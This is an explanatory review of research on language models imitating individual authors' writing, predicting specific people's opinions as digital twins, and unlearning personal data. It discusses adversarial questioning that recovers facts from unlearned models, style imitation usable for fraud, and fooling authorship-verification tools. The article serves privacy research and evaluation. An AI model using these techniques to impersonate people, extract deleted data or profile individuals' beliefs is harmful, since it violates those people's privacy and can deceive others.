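In the largest of these experiments, *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had a model summarize each of about 40,000 texts by 400 everyday authors. They then gave six other models each summary with five other texts by the same author, and asked them to write a new text with the summarized content in the author's style. Four of the six also did the task with the summary alone.

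The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For attribution, an imitation counts as a success if the target is among the classifier's top five candidates. Verification compares the imitation with the original text that was summarized.

| Type of text | Authors | Attribution, real texts | Attribution, with samples | Attribution, summary only | Verification, with samples | Verification, summary only |
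|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blog posts | 100 | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 10.4% |

Gemini's almost perfect scores for imitating journalists probably overstate how well it copies their style, because it did nearly as well without seeing any of their writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the classifier could pick the right one from the topic. The verification scores have the same problem, because the imitation and the original share their content. Giving Gemini samples of a person's writing raised the attribution rate by only 4 percentage points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 16 for forum posts and 25 for blogs. Even with samples, the rate for forum posts and blogs was less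 than half the rate for real texts.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled at least 99% of the real texts in each category as human, but never more than about 54% of any model's imitations.

The measures differed most for blogs. In a follow-up with three models on a subset of the texts, the verification software accepted only 19% of the blog imitations. Yet a statistical profile of each author's vocabulary and punctuation placed the imitations closer to the target than to other authors 83% of the time, about the same as for real posts (82%). The models apparently picked up habits that are easy to count but missed others that the verification software relied on.

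Zeng and Nini controlled for topic by having GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of every target. They used four kinds of prompt to imitate emails, text messages and tweets, and tested the results with six authorship verification methods like those forensic linguists use. The methods generally did not attribute the imitations to the targets. Some rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied.

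### Different from each other, but not like the target

Sawant's experiment helps explain how a model can adapt to each person without sounding like any of them. Qwen wrote 1,000 short blog posts from neutral summaries of the bloggers' real posts. In the control condition, it received only the summary. In the others, it also received five of the blogger's posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or the blogger's posts alongside contrasting posts by other people.

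When Sawant used the first sentence of each real post as the prompt, an AI judge classified 50% of the control texts as possibly the blogger's, compared with 22% when the prompt was a neutral summary. The first sentence had revealed some of the blogger's style.

Sawant then used LUAR to identify which blogger each imitation was meant to copy. When imitations were compared with one another, LUAR distinguished pairs with the same target from pairs with different targets at an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. When imitations were compared with real posts, the AUC fell to 0.632. Imitations of two different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, higher than the 0.756 for real posts by a single blogger. Qwen had varied its own style slightly for each target, and LUAR could detect the variations.

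Part of the 0.918 may be due to topic, because the prompts for each target summarized that blogger's own posts. Adding samples of the blogger's writing raised the similarity to real posts only slightly, from 0.484 in the control condition to 0.508, or from −1.09 to −0.91 on the scale above.

These positions are hard to interpret because LUAR's developers didn't train it on AI-written text. A text may score below the floor partly because it sounds like a model, not because it doesn't sound like the target. Sawant replies that a tool that only detected AI text couldn't tell the targets apart, but LUAR's scores could reflect both AI style and the target's style. It is fairer to compare the imitations' similarity to their target with their similarity to other bloggers. These averaged 0.497 and 0.459, a gap of 0.038. By this measure, the imitations had less than a third of the individuality of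 real posts, for which the gap is 0.130.

### Copying instead of imitating

Newer models imitate individual writers better, though not always by learning their style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by each target and asked for a review of a product in a different category. They compared reviews using LUAR distance, where lower means more similar. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance to the target's samples was below 0.265, the cutoff that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

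The table shows five of the models, with each one's position calculated from these reference points.

| Model | Average distance | Position | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 0.41 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | −0.03 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | −0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | −0.64 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | −0.68 | 1.5% |

Much of Gemini 3 Pro's lead came from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, and with a prompt that forbade copying, they still contained 690. Two sets of real reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), which compares automatic measures with human ratings in ten languages, avoids confusing copying with style by scoring content that leaks from the samples separately.

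Claude Opus 4.5 copied little, and its imitations were about as far from the target's writing as a stranger's reviews were. Even these results may overstate how well the models imitate people, because Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers whose writing was most consistent. Within that group, the more consistent reviewers were generally easier to imitate, while an unusual style made no clear difference. Part of the effect of consistency may be arithmetic, since it is easier to be close to all of someone's texts when they are close to each other.

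All these models are now at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

### Imitation from a username alone

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model can imitate someone without any samples of their writing. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, they gave Opus 5.5 the username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. Opus 5.5 then received each comment and had to name its author. The table counts an account as recognized if Opus 5.5 named it for at least one of the two imitations.

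| Opus 5.5 rated the account as familiar | Opus 5.5 had identified it from real comments | Accounts | Recognized from an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

The last row is a floor. If the username or the forum had been enough to reveal the answer, Opus 5.5 should have recognized some of those 149 accounts too. The ceiling for the first row is high but not exactly 100%, because a model that has identified someone from one real comment may fail to identify them from the next.

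The prompt contained none of the person's writing, unlike in the experiments with samples, so for the 74 accounts Opus 5.5 must have retained something that links the username to a way of posting. The link works in both directions.

Having a model judge its own imitations can't show that they are accurate. If Opus 5.5 wrongly associated the commenter Quillfern with long sentences and Latin plant names, it would put these in the imitation, find them there and answer "Quillfern" when asked who wrote it. Anyone who knew Quillfern's comments would be unconvinced.

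The table offers some evidence against this explanation. If Opus 5.5 were only recognizing its own caricatures, it should have done well on all the accounts it considered familiar. Instead, it did about ten times better on those it could also identify from real comments, where its impression must have been at least partly right. Still, an impression can be accurate enough to identify someone but too crude to imitate their writing. Sawant's imitations were also easy to tell apart, even though they were far from the real posts.

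An imitation could also be matched to the right person by its topic rather than its style. If Quillfern often writes about tomato blight on clay soil, an imitation that mentions both could lead Opus 5.5 to the right username even if none of the phrasing is Quillfern's. Naming the forum doesn't prevent this, since regular members often have their own favourite subjects. As with attribution, this matters little for measuring retention, but it matters for fraud, because a fraudster needs a message about a bank transfer to sound like the target.

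A stronger test would assign every account the same unfamiliar subject, then compare the imitations with real comments using LUAR and a model from another company. Forum members who know the account could also try to pick the real comment from a pair. Imitations of other users of the same forum would serve as the baseline.

Wang and colleagues found that models struggle to imitate everyday authors, which is compatible with this result. They tested older models and used software to compare the imitations with real writing, a harder test to pass than being recognized by the model that wrote the imitations.

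### Why recognizing a style may be easier than producing it

Imitating an author's style convincingly is harder than recognizing it. Recognition takes only enough clues to rule out everyone else, sometimes just one, while a model imitating the author must get many habits right at once and avoid its own usual habits. Suppose a writer has 20 distinctive habits. A reader with a 10% chance of noticing each one has an 88% chance of noticing at least one, but a model with a 90% chance of reproducing each one has only a 12% chance of reproducing all 20. Real verification software doesn't require a perfect match, but the asymmetry is similar.

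Models' own writing habits are hard to hide. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it named the right company 98% of the time. Those texts weren't imitations of particular people, but Sawant found that Qwen and GLM-4 each kept a recognizable style of their own when imitating someone.

There is also some direct evidence that models that are better at verifying who wrote a text are not always better at imitating the writer. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) compared four models on both tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at verifying authorship, with 89% accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini was only 45% accurate but produced the best imitations. This evidence is weak because each dataset had only three to five authors and the measures of imitation were crude. On one of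 these measures, word overlap, the best model scored 0.13 and the worst 0.11.

### What fine-tuning and base models might change

All the imitation experiments above relied on prompting. Sawant concludes that a model's style is built into its architecture and that closing the gap probably requires further training. The first claim isn't well supported, since Sawant tested only two chat models. Their shared blandness might come from chat training, which base models haven't had. A base model might therefore be better at continuing a page of Quillfern's comments, but none of these experiments tested one.

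There is more evidence that fine-tuning works. Gupta and Ishihara cite two 2024 studies in which training a separate version of a model for each author improved personalized writing. They also cite a 2025 attack using open models that fooled verification software in up to 78% of impersonation attempts, so a determined adversary could succeed where simple prompts fail. Fine-tuning needs a lot of the target's writing, which an adversary could collect for Quillfern but probably not for Celeste.

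If a fine-tuned model imitated the target successfully, that wouldn't show that the original model had retained anything about them, because the adversary supplied the target's writing. To measure retention, a researcher would have to prompt the model with only the target's name before fine-tuning it. Even a perfect imitation of someone's style could express opinions they don't hold, so a researcher would have to test separately whether the model can predict their survey answers.

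## Predicting a particular person's beliefs

A researcher can test whether a model can predict what Aino thinks by asking them both the same survey questions and counting how often their answers match. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how often Aino gives the same answers when asked again, and how often someone who knew only her age, nationality and education would guess them correctly.

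### Scoring against the person's own consistency

People often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, because they misread it the first time or have no firm view. Researchers therefore survey everyone twice and use the second survey, the retest, to normalize the model's score:

normalized score = share of answers the model matches ÷ share the person repeats

Suppose Aino repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 68%. Its normalized score is 85%, which sounds close to a full copy of her opinions. But if a guess from demographics matches 60%, that guess already has a normalized score of 75%. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over the guess:

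share of the gap closed = (model − guess) ÷ (retest − guess)

In this example, the model closes (68 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 40% of the gap.

The retest isn't a true upper limit either. If Aino wavers on a yes/no question and says "yes" 80% of the time, two of her answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts "yes" will match 80% of her answers, for a normalized score of 118% (0.80 / 0.68).

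### Simulating people from interviews and surveys

Most of the evidence comes from digital twins, which are models that answer new questions as a particular person would, usually with a lot of information about that person in the prompt. The best-known study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which reported a normalized score of 85%. A later revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

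An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and retook it two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model the interview, the survey answers or both, but always withheld the answer to the question they were testing. They also dropped test questions that overlapped with the interview.

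The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy figures.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | −6% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

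When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the participants' way of speaking contributed little. The interviews contained explicit answers to about 10% of the test questions and evidence for inferring the answers to roughly another 40%.

The extra information improved predictions of what people said, but not of what they did with money. In five economic games with real payments, the model given people's interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

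Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published a similar dataset that other researchers can use. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three surveys, then repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. The twins had to predict the answers to those 88, which came mainly from classic experiments on judgement and a pricing study. The scoring gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

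A prediction of 6 scores 83% when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale. The twins averaged 71.7% and the retest 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalized score of about 88%. Even random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% after normalization.

### Accurate on each question, poor at telling people apart

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. Using GPT-4.1, they compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with simpler alternatives.

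| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. The correlation column instead measures whether, on each question, people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves.

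Accuracy can be high while this correlation is zero. If 90% of people support a policy, a model that predicts "support" for everyone is right 90% of the time but can't distinguish supporters from opponents. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One model predicts 3 for both, while another predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

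A correlation across questions for one person is less informative. Most people like and dislike much the same things, so a model can score well by predicting the average person. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlation in the original study by Park and colleagues was also calculated across questions for each person.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the twins' accuracy comes from predicting the average person. They split each answer into parts:

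answer = average answer to the question + the person's stable deviation + noise

The stable deviation combines general tendencies with views on specific questions. Aino might agree with survey statements slightly more than other people do, whatever the subject, and she might also be unusually hostile to spelling reform. Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average was stable. General tendencies accounted for 6.4 percentage points of this and question-specific views for 54.8.

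The twins' predicted deviations explained only 5.3% of the variance in the real ones, compared with a maximum of 61.2%. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part of these deviations, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins. This baseline also beat the models in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues tested. It requires other people's answers to the same question, which an adversary may not have, but it uses no information about the individual.

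The predictions did contain a small amount of information specific to each participant. When the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions for the 19 new studies to other participants, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%.

These results seem to conflict with the revised study by Park and colleagues, in which the best simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. A newer model may explain some of the difference, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the 19 studies. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes, whereas the Twin-2K-500 prompts often had little to do with the test questions. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about support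 for policies, but less than 1% on the rest.

Knowing a person's related opinions doesn't always improve predictions much. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested whether a model could predict if someone would agree with a proposition. On religion, the model's score rose from 50.0 with no information about the person to 63.1 with demographics, and to 65.7 with both demographics and the person's other beliefs. On politics, the corresponding scores were 50.1, 57.5 and 58.5.

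### Stereotypes and people who are too consistent

When a model has too little information about someone, it tends to fall back on what it expects of people like them. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic information than to those of the real people. Toubia and colleagues give two examples of the errors this can cause. About 45% of the human participants supported increased deportations, but 74.1% of the twins opposed them. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of their twins.

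Simulated people's opinions also match their political ideology more closely than real people's do. In the GSS data, the average correlation between real people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 when the model was given only demographics, and 0.38 when it was given interviews and surveys. A real gardener might want both stricter pesticide rules and lower taxes, but a simulation is more likely to give them views from only one side.

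Park and colleagues found that richer prompts can shift a simulation from the stereotype towards the person. Simulations built from a short self-description agreed more with a demographic prediction than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations built from a two-hour interview and the person's survey answers agreed more with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

A model that gives the same answer repeatedly may still be wrong. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models predict members' votes three times each. The models gave the same prediction all three times in 87.1% of cases, yet they made many errors and rarely predicted abstentions. An employer who asked a chatbot several times about an employee's politics could get the same stereotype each time and mistake it for knowledge about that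 employee.

### Tests that start from a name

The digital-twin studies above supply information about the person in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model has retained anything about that person from training. The same is true of imitation from writing samples.

Some evidence concerns predictions from names alone, but only for politicians, who receive media coverage that private individuals do not. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT placed US senators on an ideological scale that closely matched one based on their votes. It argues that such placements mostly reflect how people perceive politicians, since models learn from media coverage.

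Kreutner and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict how members of the European Parliament voted on 47 occasions in 2024. They gave the model each member's name and speeches from the debate, with the speakers' names and parties removed. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.681 (weighted across the types of vote), compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote. Adding the member's national party raised the score to 0.722, so the name alone helped much less than the party. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the correct European political group at least once for 150 of 653 members, though some of these mentions may have been guesses because there are only a handful of groups.

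Two other tests involve people more like Quillfern and Aino, but both give the model the person's own texts. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) has a model predict the position a Hacker News user will take in a new discussion, given the user's positions and comments in eight recent ones. *MirrorMind* (2025) simulates 200 academics, using 30 to 60 publications for each, and its factual questions are about what they have worked on, not what they believe.

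No published test seems to have given a model only a private individual's name or username and compared its predictions with that person's own opinions, so it is unknown whether models can reconstruct such people's beliefs from training data.

### An experiment that would measure it

A suitable test could combine parts of the existing studies:

1. Recruit consenting academics, bloggers and forum users who write under a consistent name, along with some people who have published almost nothing.
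2. In a separate prompt, have the model rate its familiarity with each name or username.
3. Ask the participants privately about subjects on which opinions differ. Have them mark any opinion they have ever published, and repeat the questions two weeks later.
4. Pair each participant with a stranger of similar age, sex, nationality and education who works in the same field or posts in the same forum.
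5. Give the model only the name or username and the question, without web search, tools or chat memory.
6. Compare its predictions for each participant with that participant's answers and with the matched stranger's answers.

The familiarity ratings would indicate which people to check for an effect, since they predicted whose writing the models could identify in the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues. But the ratings don't prove that a model retained information about a person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of made-up names, so the test should include made-up names too.

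The main result would be the gap between the two comparisons in step 6. If the predictions for Aino match 64% of her answers and 61% of another Finnish linguist's, only three percentage points come from anything specific to her. The other 61% could come from her name, her profession or the popularity of the opinions. A control username should suggest the same interests as the original, so the control for "Quillfern" should also suggest an interest in plants.

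With 200 participants and 50 questions each, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 1.3 points if all the answers were independent, and somewhat wider in practice. The margin for Aino alone would be about 19 points, so the experiment could show that models retain the beliefs of people like her without showing that they have retained hers.

Researchers should report published and unpublished opinions separately, because a model could predict an opinion Quillfern has posted by remembering the post. If the model predicts unpublished opinions more accurately than the matched stranger's answers would allow, it has retained enough about Quillfern to infer new opinions. This advantage is probably small for most people, since even 500 survey answers in the prompt produced a correlation of only about 0.2. It could be larger for people who post heavily, whose comments may cover closely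 related questions.

### Changes of mind

Retesting people after two weeks corrects for careless or wavering answers, but not for views that have changed in the years since they wrote the text in the training data. Suppose Quillfern opposed a new bypass in 2016 and now supports it. A model that recalls the old comments will give the wrong answer, and because Quillfern answers the same way in both tests, the error will look like the model's failure to recall the comments.

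Researchers could ask participants whether they have changed their minds and compare the model's answer with both their old and current opinions. They could also ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends. Kreutner and colleagues similarly tested Llama on votes held after its stated cutoff, so the model was unlikely to have read the results.

Recalling the 2016 opinion would be evidence that the model had retained something about Quillfern, but it could mislead a neighbour who asked what Quillfern thinks of the bypass today.

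## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

If Quillfern now supports the bypass and wants the old opinion gone, deleting the forum comments won't change a model that has already trained on them. The developer would have to change the model. Unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

### The model that never saw the data

Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. A retrained model can't hold anything that came only from the forget set, so it is the reference for judging methods that take less compute. Retraining is rarely practical, because a single deletion request would mean repeating all of pretraining.

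A model retrained without Aino's data still gets some answers about her right. For example, it might infer from her name that she speaks Finnish. The target for unlearning is therefore the retrained model's accuracy, not zero. Accuracy below that target can also leak information. If a model gives one answer about Aino far less often than it does for people with similar names, that answer is probably the true one.

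Retraining also doesn't prevent false statements. A model trained without any mention of Arve Hjalmar Holmen could still generate a false claim that he was convicted of a crime, so unlearning is a poor remedy for people who complain about made-up biographies.

### How the methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model briefly on the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, making the correct answer less probable by minimizing

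gradient ascent loss = average of log p(answer | question) over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon collapses and produces gibberish. A common remedy, gradient difference, trains the model normally on the retain set at the same time.

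Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which eases off as the answer becomes less likely. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. Then

NPO loss = (2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a setting the researcher chooses. The strength of each push, compared with gradient ascent, is

weight = 2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before unlearning. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. SimNPO, a variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

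Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations instead of targeting its answers:

RMU loss = ‖activations on forget text − c·u‖² + ‖activations on retain text − original activations‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term drives the activations towards a meaningless pattern when the model processes text from the forget set. The second term keeps them as they were on other text.

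Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) has the model generate plausible alternative answers, then trains it to prefer these to the original. If the original answer was Aino's employer, the model would learn to name a different employer. This seems a bad choice for a real person, since it replaces a privacy problem with the kind of false statement that led to the complaint about Holmen. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", which is safer, although a retrained model might well guess instead.

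Prompt-based unlearning methods do not change the model's weights. In-context unlearning (ICUL) adds examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question the model should no longer answer. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) adds a short sequence of learned numbers that steers the model away from the data it is meant to forget. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these additions. ICUL also requires the developer to know which fact a question is about, so the developer may have to keep a record of the information the person wanted deleted.

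### A test with 200 invented authors

The usual benchmark is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, researchers control everything the model learns about them. They can also create the ideal reference, a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors (the retain set), because this takes little compute.

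To see what a model still knows, Maini and colleagues compare how likely it finds wrong and right answers:

truth ratio = average likelihood of five wrong answers ÷ likelihood of a reworded correct answer

The likelihoods are adjusted for length. A low ratio means the model favours the truth, even if it no longer says so.

The benchmark's main score, forget quality, comes from comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference model:

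1. Calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, for both models.
2. At each possible cutoff, find the share of questions below it for each model.
3. Take the largest difference between the two shares, D.
4. Calculate how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the two models' ratios followed the same distribution. This probability, a p-value, is the forget quality.

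A forget quality of 0.95 therefore means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that the model has forgotten 95% of the facts. A test with few questions can miss a difference. When the model is meant to forget two authors, the test has only 40 questions, and the test statistic D must exceed about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a D of about 0.10 is enough.

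A model that produces gibberish can also score well, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report a second score, model utility, which combines results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge. None of their baseline methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even when forgetting just two authors, and forgetting more authors severely reduced utility. In one detailed example, the damage was worst for the other invented authors, smaller for real ones and slight for general knowledge. If the same pattern holds for real people, deleting Aino from a model could damage its answers about other linguists.

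Later methods do much better on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the authors. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a method called EASE matched or approached the retrained reference model on Llama 2 7B.

Rankings of unlearning methods depend heavily on how researchers combine the scores. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on forgetting, privacy and utility, and its ranking changed when it combined these measures differently. In one ranking, SimNPO came first with a combined score of 0.53, close to the reference model's 0.58, while NPO and AltPO scored only 0.15. Gradient difference came last because it overshot, with a forgetting score of 0.97 compared with 0.31 for the reference model, which was never trained on the authors to be forgotten.

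### Famous people and private ones

Other benchmarks, such as RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), use real people. RWKU requires a released model to forget everything it knows about famous people. Dorna and colleagues contrast this with TOFU, where researchers first teach the model the facts it must forget. RWKU is more realistic in that the model learned the facts in pretraining, but researchers have no version of the model trained without each person's data to compare against.

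Famous people are also an odd test of privacy. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president, who appears in many documents about other things. They expect deletion requests to come mainly from people who appear in only a few documents, and they are optimistic that a model can forget such people without much damage.

That seems plausible, but a private person's facts may be harder to find. A researcher can use an encyclopedia to write questions about a president, but the developer may not know which facts about Celeste the model has learned, if any. If the model never learned her directory entry well enough to produce it, every unlearning method will appear to work.

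TOFU's invented authors don't fully represent private people. The model trains on 20 question-answer pairs about each author five times, at the end of training and in the same format as the test. Few people with only one web page about them appear that often in training data.

### When the questions try harder

TOFU's standard scores come from plain questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether more persistent questioning could recover the answers. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, released the paper in August 2026 and publicized it on 30 November in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

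The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods. For the four that change the weights, a second model then wrote adversarial questions in eight styles about two authors targeted for unlearning, and revised the questions that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

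| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Adversarial success, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |

The success rate for the unprotected base model was 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that high forget quality can create a false sense of security.

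The two prompt-based methods were left out because their forget quality fell towards zero as the forget set grew. Much of this fall comes from the larger number of questions in the statistical test. The p-values imply that the largest gap between SPUL and the reference model was about 0.23 with two authors in the forget set and 0.14 with 20. SPUL came closer to the reference model, but its score fell because the test had ten times as many questions and could detect a smaller gap.

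The adversarial success rates have a more serious problem. The paper gives no rate for a model that never saw the two authors, and without that floor nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% is memory. If the 87.5% is the rate before unlearning, then

share still recoverable = (rate after unlearning − floor) ÷ (rate before unlearning − floor)

If the floor is zero, 83% of the recoverable information survived NPO. The share falls to 61% with a floor of 50%, and to 16% with a floor of 70%. The 87.5% is also ambiguous. It probably refers to the model after it learned about the authors, but elsewhere the paper uses "base" for the original Llama model, which had never seen them. If the 87.5% refers to that model, it is itself the floor.

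A model that had never seen the data would probably still appear to leak many facts, because some are easy to guess and the judge makes mistakes. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his surname. Another successful attack recovered his gender. When one of the researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand, seven were right. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks, including one that gave the wrong occupation for both of the author's parents but scored 0.739.

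The closest available baseline comes from Maini and colleagues, who measured how much of the correct wording appeared in models' answers. Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 before training on the invented authors and 0.98 after. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, scored 0.44 before and 0.87 after. Models that haven't been trained on an author can therefore match much of an answer by repeating the question and adding stock phrases. Gupta and colleagues' judge measured something different, but its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with a similar measure of overlap, so its threshold of 0.2 may be easy to pass.

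The attack may also raise the score a model can get without knowing the answer. It follows a method from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), in which the model that writes the questions is given the correct answer. Its questions could therefore contain hints that an adversary who doesn't know the answer couldn't provide. Running the same questions on the reference model would correct for hints, lucky guesses and the judge's errors.

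Some of the recovered answers are nevertheless hard to explain without memorization. After AltPO, the model still output the name of the literary prize that GPT-4 had assigned to Al-Kuwaiti. After NPO, it repeated word for word a long sentence about how another invented author's parents had influenced his writing. The experiment therefore shows that some facts survive unlearning, but it doesn't measure how many.

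Gupta and colleagues also put plain questions to the unlearned models in seven other languages. Only 2.95% of the responses overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks. The leak rate was the same for all four unlearning methods in German (10%) and in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese (zero in each). This suggests that the rate depended more on the wording of the questions and answers than on the unlearning method. If the researchers compared the responses with English answers, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored near zero.

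### Hidden or erased

A stricter definition of removal looks at the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, as an example. If unlearning has erased the year, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had learned 1949. In symbols, with U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, the mutual information is zero:

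I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger devised a test:

1. Collect facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Retraining a model on some of the facts it was made to unlearn can't teach it the remaining ones. If it starts answering questions about those correctly again, unlearning must have left the answers in the weights and only suppressed them.

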